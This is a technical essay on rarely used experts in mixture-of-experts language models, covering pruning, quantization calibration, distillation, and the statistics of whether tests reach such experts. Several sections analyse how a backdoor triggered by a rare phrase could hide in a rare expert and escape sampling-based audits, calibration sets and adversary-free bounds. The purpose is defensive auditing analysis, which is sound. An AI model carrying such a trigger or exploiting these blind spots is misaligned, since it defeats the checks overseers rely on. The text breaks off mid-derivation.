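Which experts appear rarely used also depends on the calibration data. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports how often a 35-billion-parameter model used each expert on 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and 500,000 tokens of code. The 64 most used experts in a layer overlapped by only 16% between the two, compared with 25% by chance. An engineer who kept only the experts used most on Wikipedia text would delete most of those used most on code.

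Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, provide the clearest evidence that pruning experts can remove abilities. They pruned four models with REAP, which scores each expert by its gate weight times the size of its output, averaged over the calibration tokens routed to it. A rarely used expert can still score well, but one that receives no calibration tokens scores zero and is pruned first.

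They deleted a quarter of the experts in each layer, using either English or Lithuanian calibration text. The table shows what share of each language's expert selections went to the deleted experts in the original model, and how much prediction error on Wikipedia articles rose after pruning.

| Calibration text | English selections lost | Lithuanian selections lost | Rise in English error | Rise in Lithuanian error |
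| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 13.6% | 20.2% | 5.2% | 55.2% |
| Lithuanian | 15.3% | 12.2% | 5.6% | 3.2% |

Both versions lost the same number of experts, so the extra damage to Lithuanian must come from which ones were removed. In the worst case, Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy on a reading test in Lithuanian fell from 89.9% to 22.3%, slightly worse than guessing. Its accuracy on the same questions in English fell by only one point, to 93.3%, so an auditor who tested only in English would have missed almost all of the damage.

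Losing experts reduced accuracy more in Lithuanian than in English. When one model that degraded in both languages was excluded, each percentage point of lost Lithuanian selections was associated with a drop in accuracy of about 1.85 points, while lost English selections had no measurable effect. One reason may be that Lithuanian depends on fewer experts. In the last layers, eight experts handled 55% to 72% of its selections, compared with 19% to 39% for English, and English calibration deleted between one and three of those eight on average.

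Rasymas and Kvedaras did not restore the experts individually, so their experiment does not show which ones were indispensable. They cite a more targeted study in which researchers disabled the Qwen3-30B-A3B experts that were used for only one language. This mainly harmed performance in that language when the experts were in early or late layers, and had very little effect when they were in the middle layers.

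Some languages are less vulnerable to pruning with English calibration data. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) finds that, for seven languages, English calibration worked about as well as calibration in the target language under moderate pruning and fell behind only under aggressive pruning. Lithuanian makes up 0.17% of a recent large web crawl, which may explain why it is more vulnerable.

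The removed experts had received a fifth of the selections on Lithuanian text, so they were underused in English rather than rare on all text. Pruning studies reveal much less about what an expert does if it runs on one token in 10,000 in every language, because standard benchmarks would contain too few of those tokens for its removal to change the scores noticeably.

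## Why a test sample can miss a rare expert

To test a rare expert, an auditor must first get it to run. Suppose the expert's usage on some data is $p$, and the auditor draws $n$ tokens from the same data, each independent of the others. One token misses the expert with probability $1-p$, so all of them miss it with probability

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

where the approximation holds for small $p$. If $p$ is 0.00001, or one token in 100,000, a test of 100,000 tokens activates the expert once on average but misses it completely 37% of the time. To bring that chance down to 5%, $np$ must equal the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. The auditor therefore needs about $3/p$ tokens, or 300,000 in this case.

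| Usage | Tokens for a 95% chance of activation | Chance that 100,000 tokens miss the expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 300 | practically zero |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 0.005% |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 37% |
| 0.0001% | 3 million | 90% |

Three hundred thousand tokens is about the length of two or three novels, so this test would be easy to run. Real tests are harder because tokens are not independent and an expert can run many times without producing all of its possible effects.

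If an expert never runs in a sample of $n$ independent tokens, the auditor can use the statistical rule of three to say with 95% confidence that the expert's usage rate is below about $3/n$.

The rule covers a single expert chosen in advance, but Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 10,240 experts. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) discusses a bound of $\ln(M/0.05)/n$ that holds for all $M$ categories at once with 95% confidence. For 10,240 experts this is $12.2/n$, so the auditor needs about four times as many tokens to get the same limit on usage. Setting $M$ to the number of experts that did not run in the sample would give a smaller bound but invalidate the guarantee, because those experts are chosen after seeing the data.

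*Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* reports that no layer of its 35-billion-parameter model had more than one expert that never ran in 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text or of code, and that the typical layer had none. An expert that stayed idle on the Wikipedia text would run on fewer than about one in 40,000 tokens of similar text if the tokens were independent, but tokens from the same article are not.

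### Tokens come in documents

Tokens in one document share a subject, a language and often a format, all of which affect routing. Suppose one prompt in 2,000 activates a certain expert. A test of 1,000 independently chosen prompts misses it with probability $(1 - 1/2000)^{1000}$, or 61%, however many tokens the prompts contain. To have a 95% chance of activating it, a test needs about 6,000 prompts.

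The token formula can be badly wrong here. Suppose each prompt has 1,000 tokens and the expert runs on 2% of the tokens in the prompts that use it. Its usage is again 0.00001, but the test now has a million tokens, so the formula gives a miss probability of 0.005%, while the true probability is still 61%.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies to safety tests. A sample of $n$ items in clusters of size $m$ is worth about

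$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent items, where $\rho$ is the correlation between items in the same cluster. In the example, $\rho$ works out at 0.02, so the million tokens are worth about 48,000 independent ones. Putting 48,000 into the token formula gives a miss probability of 62%, very close to the right answer. Kaur describes this substitution as a rough approximation, and it would not always work so well.

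It is less clear how strongly real routing clusters. *A Spatio-Temporal Expert Prefetching Framework for Efficient MoE-based LLM Inference* (2026) reports that consecutive tokens share nearly twice as many experts as they would under independent routing. For a layer that selects 8 of 128 experts, that would mean sharing about one expert instead of half of one. In *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), repetition between neighbouring tokens was close to chance in the first layer but well above it in layers 15 and 31. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that the set of active experts in gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next changed at nearly every token. These findings can both be true, because a set that keeps only one of its eight experts has still changed.

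Differences in expert use between documents matter more to an auditor than differences between neighbouring tokens. In *ELDR* (2026), groups of requests from one kind of task activated 17% to 21% fewer experts at each step than mixed groups, and groups in one language activated 3% to 10% fewer. Muennighoff and colleagues found that some OLMoE experts receive nearly every occurrence of certain tokens, especially in code from GitHub and papers from arXiv. If a rare expert mainly handles such tokens, it will run often in a few documents and hardly at all in the rest.

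Evidence also suggests that the effect is mild for typical experts. Lasy and colleagues compared experts' use across the sections of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. Most experts drew tokens from each section roughly in proportion to its share of the whole. The researchers attribute this to each expert's narrow subjects being scattered across all the sections. An expert is therefore less likely to be confined to one broad kind of text, but a narrow subject can still fall within a few documents. An auditor can check whether this happens in a particular model by counting the prompts in which each expert runs, as well as the tokens.

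Prompts form clusters too, since test writers often produce many of them from one template. Kaur calculates that if prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, the test's effective size is 29% of its nominal size. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the margin of error on a model's average score, as if the test had about a ninth as many questions. A thousand prompts written from 20 templates may therefore provide closer to 20 independent chances of reaching a rare expert than 1,000.

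### The expert runs, but the behaviour does not appear

Activating an expert is only the first requirement. A harmful behaviour may also need some further condition $c$, such as a particular phrase in the input. The behaviour then occurs at the rate

$$q = p \times P(c \mid \text{expert runs})$$

and $q$ takes the place of $p$ in the earlier formulas. Consider an expert with a usage of 1%, and a condition that holds on one in a million of the tokens it receives. The rate is one in 100 million, so a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour takes about 300 million tokens. The auditor would probably have activated the expert within the first 300 tokens, and by the end it would have run about three million times. A test set can thus activate every expert in a model and still miss the behaviour.

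The condition will usually be the larger obstacle. In the two Qwen models that Zhou and colleagues examined, almost every expert ran at least once in about a million tokens of mixed text, but an attacker can make the condition as rare as they like. For example, a sequence of several unrelated words may never occur in any natural data set.

Even in unmodified models, an expert's activity on one kind of text is a poor predictor of what it does on another. Zhou and colleagues compared the most important neurons for each of five domains and found too little overlap for changes in routing alone to explain. If only routing changed, the neurons within each expert would keep the same order of importance in every domain. Chance differences between documents don't explain the low overlap either, because separate sets of documents from a single domain shared 51% to 76% of these neurons, well above the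 overlap between domains.

The second probability in the formula must be calculated only over tokens that reach the expert. Suppose a trigger appears on one token in 100 million and always causes the router to select an expert that is used on one token in 100,000. Then one in 1,000 of the expert's tokens contains the trigger, and the behaviour occurs as often as the trigger does, on one token in 100 million. Multiplying the expert's usage by the trigger's overall frequency would give a rate 100,000 times too low. In this case, hiding the behaviour in a rare expert makes it no harder to find by random sampling, because the trigger's rarity determines how many tokens the auditor needs.

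### What zero failures allow an auditor to conclude

A test with no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur calculates that zero failures in 520 independent prompts gives an upper limit of 0.57%, or about one in 174, at 95% confidence. For 2,100 prompts, the limit is about one in 701.

These limits provide little information about failures that were already expected to be very rare. Suppose an auditor thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. On Kaur's figures, 520 prompts without a failure would cut the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result cuts it only to 44%. When both rates are even lower, a clean result is almost as likely under either, so it should barely change the auditor's beliefs.

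The number of tests therefore matters as much as the number of failures. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported failure rate of 0% may not mean zero failures unless the developer also gives the number of trials and the rounding rule. One failure in 1,000 trials becomes 0% when rounded to a whole percentage. A count of zero false activations in a backdoored model should likewise be reported with the number of trials.

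Larger tests help, but not enough to catch the rarest failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested unreleased OpenAI models by giving them the openings of real conversations and having them write the next reply. They note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The formula gives a 90% chance of missing it. Such a failure could soon occur many times after release, because deployed models answer billions of queries a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). A behaviour that occurs once in 100 million tokens would occur about 10,000 times a day in a service that processed a trillion tokens a day.

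Some methods estimate the probability of rare events with far fewer samples. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) sample prompts, keep those that produce the most severe responses, vary them to find more prompts whose responses are at least as severe, and repeat. If a tenth of the prompts pass each stage, six stages reach an event with a probability of one in a million. They used this method to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive responses, sometimes with as few as 200 evaluations.

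Jones and colleagues instead measure how likely each test query is to produce the behaviour, even if it usually doesn't, and extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

Both methods need a partial sign of the behaviour to follow, such as a response that is somewhat too long or a query with a small chance of getting a harmful answer. But an unselected expert has no effect on the output, and if the behaviour also needs an exact phrase, there may be no sign of it until the whole phrase is present. An expert's router score does change gradually, so a staged search might find inputs that activate the expert, but it would still have to find the phrase.

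### Estimating what the sample has not reached

The bounds so far use only the experts or failures that never appeared. Good–Turing estimation uses the ones that appeared exactly once. If $f_1$ experts each ran in exactly one of $n$ prompts, the estimate is

$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

This estimates the average number of unseen experts that the next prompt will activate. That number is never lower than the chance that the prompt activates at least one unseen expert, and it is close to that chance when it is small.

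*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) explains the estimate by leaving out one observation at a time. Here, that means leaving out each prompt in turn and counting the experts that no other prompt activated. These counts add up to $f_1$, the number of experts that ran in exactly one prompt, so the average is $f_1/n$ per prompt. Because the prompts are independent draws from the same data, a new prompt should activate about as many unseen experts, on average, as a left-out one. For example, if four experts ran in exactly one of 10,000 prompts, about one new prompt in 2,500 should activate an expert that the test never reached. Counting by prompt also avoids the problem of activations clustering within a prompt.

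Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought this method to software testing from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate how many species a survey has missed. He argues that if a test has found no security flaw, the chance that the next input reveals one is no greater than the chance that it reveals anything new. In a total of 8.2 months of automated testing on six programs, he found that the estimates had fairly low bias, even though the testing tool chose new inputs based on earlier results.

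No expert in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B or Qwen3.6-35B-A3B ran in only one half of the documents that Zhou and colleagues used, so none can have run in exactly one document. The Good–Turing estimate for both models is therefore zero on this mixture of text. By the rule of three's logic, however, a count of zero is compatible with a true average of up to about three, so unseen experts could still run in up to roughly one document in 400.

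Good–Turing estimates can also have large errors in the worst case. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) proves that their average squared error can reach at least $0.608/n$ when each observation belongs to one category. For 10,000 observations, that is a typical error of about 0.8 percentage points, about twenty times the estimate in the example. This worst case requires a large share of the observations to belong to categories seen only once. That is unlikely for experts, but an estimate based on four experts is still imprecise. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) adds that no method can reliably estimate a very small unseen probability to within a given percentage of its true value without assumptions about how the rare categories are distributed.

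The estimate is also a total across all unseen experts, so a value of one in 2,500 could come from one expert that runs that often or from 100 experts that each run in one prompt in 250,000. For this reason, Colombi and colleagues focus on the most common unseen category.

More seriously, an estimate based on experts covers only the first factor in the rate. It does not cover a harmful behaviour that belongs to an expert that has already run. An auditor could count combinations of experts instead, but a layer that selects 8 of 128 experts has 1.4 trillion possible combinations. A large share of tokens might then produce a new combination, and the estimate would mostly reflect harmless variety. Adding the failure as a category doesn't help much, because a sample of $n$ prompts provides very little information about a single category much rarer than one in $n$.

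### When deployment differs from the test

The rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate both apply only to further draws from the same source as the test sample. Kaur gives an example of what goes wrong when the source changes. Suppose a model fails on only one kind of input, which is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all of the deployment data. The test will probably find no failures, but the deployed model will fail nearly every time. A larger test of the same kind would lower the calculated limit but would not make it more relevant to deployment.

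A test sample can miss a rare expert because expert usage depends heavily on the kind of text. In *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, the difference in routing between Wikipedia text and code was about 8,200 times what sampling noise would produce, and it grew in deeper layers.

A bound on the failure rate in the test applies to deployment only with an assumption that relates the two data sets. For instance, if no input is more than 50 times as common in deployment as in the test, the failure rate in deployment is at most 50 times the rate in the test. But the test gives no such limit for failures on inputs it could never have included.

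The usual benchmarks give little support for such a strong assumption. Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This comparison covers ordinary use, and the benchmarks might be closer to real attackers' requests.

Williams and colleagues reduced the mismatch by using real conversations, and most of their predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. However, they predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse its browser as a calculator, while behaving as if it had searched the web, in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, and the rate after release was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, rather than to the choice of conversations. An outside auditor would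 usually have to rely on public conversations, which gave Williams and colleagues less accurate predictions. They also warn that old conversations may not bring out failures that depend on a model's new abilities.

### When an adversary chooses the input

An attacker who planted a trigger can use it at will. A behaviour with a rate of one in 100 million on the test data can occur on nearly all of the attacker's inputs, so neither bound limits how often the attack succeeds. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) states the corresponding limit for software, where the Good–Turing estimate describes the risk from an attacker whose resources and testing tools are no better than the tester's. An attacker who already knows the trigger is far better placed. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues likewise assume that adversaries do not adapt.

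Böhme's approach also assumes that rare things already found are a guide to those not yet found. This is plausible for the natural variety of inputs a program or model handles, but it gives no reason to expect a deliberately planted trigger to resemble anything in the sample.

An auditor can search for triggers instead of sampling, but then needs another way to judge a search that finds nothing. Kaur treats a whole search as one trial, even if it involves hundreds of prompts, because each prompt depends on the results of earlier ones. The search's value as evidence depends on how often the same procedure raises an alarm on models known to have the problem and on models known to be free of it. If those rates were 90% and 10%, a search that found nothing would divide the odds of the problem by nine. If they were 90% and 85%, it would divide the odds by only 1.5. To measure the first rate for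 backdoors, an auditor would have to plant some in test models, and the result would apply to a real attack only if the planted backdoors were about as hard to find as the real one.

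## What quantization shows about experts that calibration data miss

Engineers who compress models have measured what happens when a small data set misses an expert. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. A 4-bit weight, for example, can take only 16 values. The simplest method rounds every weight to the nearest permitted value and needs no data. Better methods run a calibration set through the model, often 128 passages from WikiText-2, and record the inputs that reach each weight matrix. They then choose the rounded weights that best preserve the matrix's outputs on those inputs. An expert that receives few calibration tokens gets weights fitted only to those tokens.

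### Why a few tokens are not enough

Let $W$ be one of an expert's weight matrices, $\hat{W}$ its rounded version, and $x_1, \dots, x_m$ the inputs from the $m$ calibration tokens that the router sent to this expert. GPTQ, one of the most widely used methods, tries to minimise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{m} \big\|(W-\hat{W})\,x_t\big\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}\big(E H E^{\top}\big), \qquad H = \sum_{t=1}^{m} x_t x_t^{\top}$$

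where $E = W - \hat{W}$ is the rounding error. The matrix $H$, called the second-moment matrix, determines which errors count. If the expert receives no tokens, $H$ is zero and every choice of rounded weights looks equally good.

A few tokens solve only part of the problem. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) points out that $H$ is singular (has no inverse) whenever an expert receives fewer tokens than its input has dimensions. Each token adds a matrix of rank one, so with $m$ tokens the rank of $H$ is at most $m$. If the input has $d$ dimensions, at least $d - m$ independent directions are perpendicular to every calibration input. A weight error along any of these directions, however large, adds nothing to the error measured on the calibration data.

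For example, suppose each token is represented by two numbers and the only calibration token is (1, 1). A rounding error of (0.3, −0.3) in the weights changes the output for this token by 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, so it appears harmless. For the token (1, −1), the same error changes the output by 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

GPTQ uses the inverse of $H$, so the software adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to $H$, a step called damping. This makes the calculation possible but adds no information about the directions missing from the calibration data. GPTQ may even shift errors into those directions, because errors there barely increase the error measured on the calibration data.

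Shortages of this kind are common in models with many small experts. *Any-Rate* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) calibrated Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 262,000 tokens, which would give each expert 16,384 if usage were even. But 970 of the 6,144 experts received fewer than 512 tokens, and one received none. Each expert's inputs have 2,048 dimensions, so the calibration data missed at least three-quarters of the directions for each of those 970. These counts are also rare direct evidence of how little some experts are used, since about 16% of them each processed less than 0.2% of the calibration tokens.

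The number of neglected experts varies with the calibration set. *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts* (2026) reports that 201 expert matrices in the same model received no tokens and 399 received only one or two. Each expert has three matrices, so these figures correspond to 67 and 133 experts. For the matrices with no tokens, the researchers used plain rounding instead.

A singular matrix does not always reduce accuracy. *Scale-QLoRA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 33.7% of the second-moment matrices for the first stage of DeepSeek-V4's experts came from fewer tokens than input dimensions, and that 40 of 11,008 experts received no tokens. It also reports no measured loss of accuracy in another case where 54.3% of the matrices came from too few tokens. Real inputs tend to vary much more in some directions than in others, so the missing directions may matter little on ordinary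 text. A benchmark that resembles the calibration data would also rarely use the neglected experts.

### What balancing the calibration set gains

Two methods try to give neglected experts more tokens. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MoEQuant*, have the model write its own calibration text, a method they call expert-balanced self-sampling. As the text grows, the software keeps the four partial passages with the lowest values of

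$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1}) + \frac{\sigma}{1.2}$$

The first term is low when the model assigns high probability to the passage's $n$ tokens. In the second, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of usage across a layer's experts, averaged over the layers, so it is low when the router spreads the passage's tokens evenly among the experts.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EAQuant*, instead start with ordinary text and add more batches until every expert has received at least

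$$r\,\frac{kN}{n}$$

tokens, where $N$ is the number of tokens in the original sample, $n$ the number of experts in a layer, and $k$ the number selected per token. An even share is $kN/n$, and they set $r = 2$. Their original sample has 524,288 tokens, so every OLMoE expert must receive at least 131,072.

*MoEQuant* and *EAQuant* both include other improvements, but they also test balanced data on its own. The table shows average accuracy on seven tasks for *MoEQuant* and five for *EAQuant*. *MoEQuant* uses GPTQ as its baseline, and *EAQuant* uses DuQuant, which also quantizes the activations (the numbers passing through the model).

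| Method | Model | Bits for weights / activations | Baseline | With balanced data | Unquantized model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *MoEQuant* | Qwen-MoE-14B | 4 / 16 | 49.00 | 49.21 | 51.20 |
| *MoEQuant* | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 4 / 16 | 39.01 | 39.87 | 40.86 |
| *MoEQuant* | Mixtral | 4 / 16 | 53.42 | 55.15 | 56.80 |
| *EAQuant* | OLMoE | 4 / 4 | 66.69 | 67.78 | 70.28 |
| *EAQuant* | OLMoE | 3 / 4 | 63.30 | 63.65 | 70.28 |
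| *EAQuant* | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 3 / 4 | 62.75 | 62.86 | 69.44 |

The gains range from 0.11 to 1.73 points, and even these may overstate the effect of balance. The largest is for Mixtral, which has only eight experts per layer and is therefore the least likely to leave an expert with too few tokens. Self-sampling also replaces Wikipedia text with text that the model wrote, which could explain much of the gain. In support of this, Mixtral's perplexity rose from 4.03 to 4.10 on WikiText-2 but fell from 7.67 to 7.38 on C4, a broad collection of web text, so the baseline had probably fitted Wikipedia too closely.

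*EAQuant* comes closer to isolating the effect of balance, but its threshold of twice the even share ($r = 2$) also gives more data to experts with average usage. With $r = 1$, which adds tokens only until the below-average experts reach an even share, OLMoE's gain at 4 bits was 0.41 points, compared with 1.09 at $r = 2$. Thresholds above $r = 2$ also gave smaller gains, such as 0.63 points at $r = 8$. Fu and colleagues suggest that too much extra sampling distorts the data, although differences this small could also be noise.

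The effect is clearer inside individual experts. In layer 15 of OLMoE, balancing reduced the average quantization error in one matrix per expert by 19.4%. The error fell in 61 of the 64 experts, and by more than half in some rarely activated ones. Benchmark accuracy rose by at most about a point, as one would expect if the improved experts handled few of the benchmark's tokens.

*QuantaSpike* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Its quantization method skipped 7,854 of the 18,432 expert matrices in Qwen3-30B-A3B because calibration provided too little data for them. Calibrating on more diverse text reduced this to 4,944, but perplexity stayed at 12.254. The paper describes its evaluation as a small diagnostic, so it could easily have missed an improvement in rare experts.

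### Running every token through every expert

Engineers can also avoid the shortage without finding better calibration text. LLM Compressor, a quantization tool from the developers of the model-serving software vLLM, runs every calibration token through every expert. According to vLLM's documentation, it keeps only the outputs of the experts that the router selected. The quantization method therefore gets data for all the experts, while the rest of the model receives the same values as in normal use. Forced routing, by contrast, lets an unselected expert affect the model's answer.

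This is the default for at least some models, and engineers can switch it off. According to vLLM, it is necessary for methods such as GPTQ and AWQ, which need data to choose the rounded weights, and for number formats that fix the activation range in advance. Without tokens, the software cannot measure that range, and the result may be unstable or contain invalid numbers.

The cost is that most of the data no longer describes the expert's real work. For an expert with usage $r_i$ on the calibration data, the average second-moment matrix becomes

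$$\bar{H}_{\text{all}} = r_i\,\bar{H}_{\text{routed}} + (1-r_i)\,\bar{H}_{\text{other}}$$

where the two matrices on the right are averages over the tokens that the router does and does not send to the expert. If usage is 0.2%, then 99.8% of the weight goes to tokens that the expert would never receive. The matrices that read the layer's input also get the same $\bar{H}_{\text{all}}$ in every expert, so GPTQ has no information about how the experts' inputs differ. If an expert handles unusual tokens, GPTQ may accept large errors on exactly those tokens to reduce small errors on common ones. Fixed activation ranges have a similar problem, since an extreme value from an irrelevant token can stretch the range and leave fewer levels for the values the expert normally handles.

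The documentation doesn't compare the accuracy of all-expert calibration with that of calibration on routed tokens alone. Another part of *MoEQuant* provides indirect evidence. It weights each token's error by the token's gate weight, whereas all-expert calibration gives full weight even to tokens whose gate weight is zero. Used alone, gate weighting raised average accuracy by 0.02 points for Qwen-MoE-14B, 0.49 for DeepSeek-MoE-16B and 0.82 for Mixtral. These gains suggest that matching calibration to real use helps, but they don't show how much accuracy all-expert calibration loses.

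Whether to calibrate an expert on only the tokens routed to it or on all tokens probably depends on how many it receives. An expert with tens of thousands of routed tokens has enough relevant data, and adding the other tokens would mostly dilute it. But calibrating an expert on only three routed tokens is close to not calibrating it at all, so adding tokens that weren't routed to it may well be better. An engineer could use only routed tokens for experts that have enough of them and add other tokens for the rest.

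### Choosing precision without calibration data

Some engineers also give more bits to the experts that seem important. Many methods judge importance partly by how often the calibration data activate an expert. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *AlphaQ* that this builds the calibration set's bias into the model. Developers of leading models rarely release their training data, so any calibration set is a substitute that may misrepresent how the model uses its experts.

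*AlphaQ* uses the weights instead. For each weight matrix $W$, it examines the largest eigenvalues of $W^{\top}W$, which show how strongly the matrix amplifies inputs in different directions. It fits their distribution to a power law, $p(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}$. A smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail, with more very large eigenvalues, which earlier research links to better training. The estimated cost of storing the matrix in $b$ bits is

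$$\left(\frac{\tilde{\alpha}}{\alpha}\right)^{\gamma} \operatorname{Var}(W)\,2^{-2b}$$

where $\tilde{\alpha}$ is the median $\alpha$ in the model and $\gamma$ sets how much differences in $\alpha$ matter. Each extra bit cuts the cost to a quarter. A solver then chooses the bits that minimise the total cost within a fixed memory budget. Only this allocation avoids calibration data, because Yang and colleagues still use GPTQ with 128 WikiText-2 samples to round the weights.

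*AlphaQ* is compared mainly with PMQ, which allocates bits using expert usage and quantization error on calibration data. At an average of 2.5 bits, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 65.88 with PMQ, 68.76 with nearly uniform precision and 69.56 with *AlphaQ*, compared with 72.84 before quantization. In this case, using calibration data to allocate bits worked less well than not trying to identify the important experts.

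A test on OLMoE at 3 bits also suggests that a calibration set can misjudge which experts matter, but this evidence is much weaker than the Lithuanian pruning results described earlier. Yang and colleagues gave PMQ six calibration sets, made from web text, mathematics, Chinese exam questions and pairs of these. The best average score was 27.69, compared with 28.86 for *AlphaQ*. But more than four-fifths of this gap comes from the Chinese exam, where guessing would score about 25% and the unquantized model scored only 31.06%. PMQ also did worse on that exam when calibrated on Chinese questions (22.66%) than on web text (25.11%), the opposite of what we would expect if it overfit to the calibration domain.

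Expert usage on calibration data can still be a helpful guide. *Q-Strata* (2026) found that routing on its calibration data was three to five times closer to routing on the WikiText-2 test set than to an even spread across experts. This supports using calibration counts for similar text, but not for other languages or subjects. Lee and colleagues allocated bits by the total gate weight each expert received in calibration. In an instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B at an average of 3 bits, this raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 63.8% to 66.7% but lowered it on GSM8K from 92.9% to 92.0%. GSM8K scores also fell slightly at the other two sizes tested, so the better average may have come partly from giving up accuracy in mathematics.

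*AlphaQ* does not necessarily protect rare experts either. Its rule gives fewer bits to matrices that look poorly trained, and a rarely used expert gets less training. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) argues nearly the reverse, that experts which learn less common tokens are more sensitive to quantization and need more bits. A method free of calibration bias can therefore still give too few bits to the experts an auditor is most worried about.

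### What carries over to testing and distillation

The rank argument also applies to test sets and transfer sets. An expert that runs on 50 tokens from either has received inputs in at most 50 independent directions, out of perhaps 2,048. Activating every expert at least once is therefore little evidence that the set covered them thoroughly, and a count of tokens per expert is more informative.

The size of the losses carries over less well to distillation. Quantization starts from the expert's original weights, so even an expert that receives no calibration tokens remains a rounded copy of itself. In *MoEQuant*'s tests, plain rounding of the weights to 4 bits reduced Mixtral's average score from 56.80 to 47.18, a large loss that still left the model usable. A student trained from scratch has no such copy of a missed expert. The modest gains from balanced calibration are therefore weak evidence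 that missing an expert would do as little harm in distillation.

Calibration needs inputs that represent an expert's normal work, while a backdoor auditor is looking for an unusual input that produces unusual behaviour. The second-moment matrix for an expert's first stage depends only on the inputs that reach that expert. If an attacker changed the expert's weights and nothing earlier in the model, its calibration inputs and this matrix would stay the same. A calibration set could therefore meet every requirement for calibrating the expert without containing the trigger.

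Self-sampling can make a calibration set less suitable for an audit, because it favours passages to which the model assigns high probability, and an attacker would normally choose a trigger that is rare in ordinary text.

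## What distillation passes on from rarely used experts

A student usually starts with no copy of its teacher's experts, unlike a quantized model, and learns about them only through the teacher's outputs on the transfer set. What it learns about a rarely used expert therefore depends on how often that expert changes those outputs.

### How little a rare behaviour counts

Let $p$ be the teacher's probabilities for the next token, $q$ the student's, and $x_t$ the text before token $t$. A common distillation loss averages the gap between them over the $T$ tokens of the transfer set:

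$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(p(\cdot\mid x_t)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_t)\big), \qquad D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly $q$ approximates $p$, and $v$ runs over all possible next tokens. If a rare behaviour affects a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the tokens, the loss splits into two parts:

$$L = (1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{common}} + \varepsilon\,L_{\text{rare}}$$

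Suppose the behaviour appears on one token in a million, and the student's average error is 0.2 nats on ordinary tokens and 5 nats on the rare ones. An error of 5 nats is equivalent to giving a probability of 0.7% to a token that the teacher gives 100%. The rare tokens then add 0.000005 nats to the loss, about one part in 40,000. A small student can reduce its loss more by very slightly improving its predictions on common text than by learning the rare behaviour. The formula also contains no term for the experts, so an expert that runs without changing the teacher's prediction has no effect on what the student learns.

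The number of examples matters as well as their share. A transfer set of a billion tokens from the same distribution would contain about 1,000 examples of this behaviour, although they might all be in a few documents. A set from another domain might contain none. Many transfer sets are also far smaller. Researchers often use 3,000 prompts with at most 512 tokens each, including the answer. That is at most about 1.5 million tokens, which would contain one or two examples.

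A thousand examples might be enough for a student model to learn a backdoor. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, trained small models to refuse any request that ended in a certain two-letter string. Two of their three student models learned this from 150 examples without any teacher. But those examples made up 5% of the training prompts, a far larger share than one in a million. Sumit and colleagues cite earlier research in which the number of examples mattered more than their share, but their own experiments varied both together.

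### Probabilities, sampled text and the student's own text

Engineers can train a student on the teacher's full probabilities, on text sampled from the teacher, or on text that the student writes and the teacher then scores. These methods differ in how much they reveal about the teacher's rare behaviour.

For sampled text, the average loss per token is

$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\big[-\ln q(v)\big] = D(p\,\|\,q) + H(p)$$

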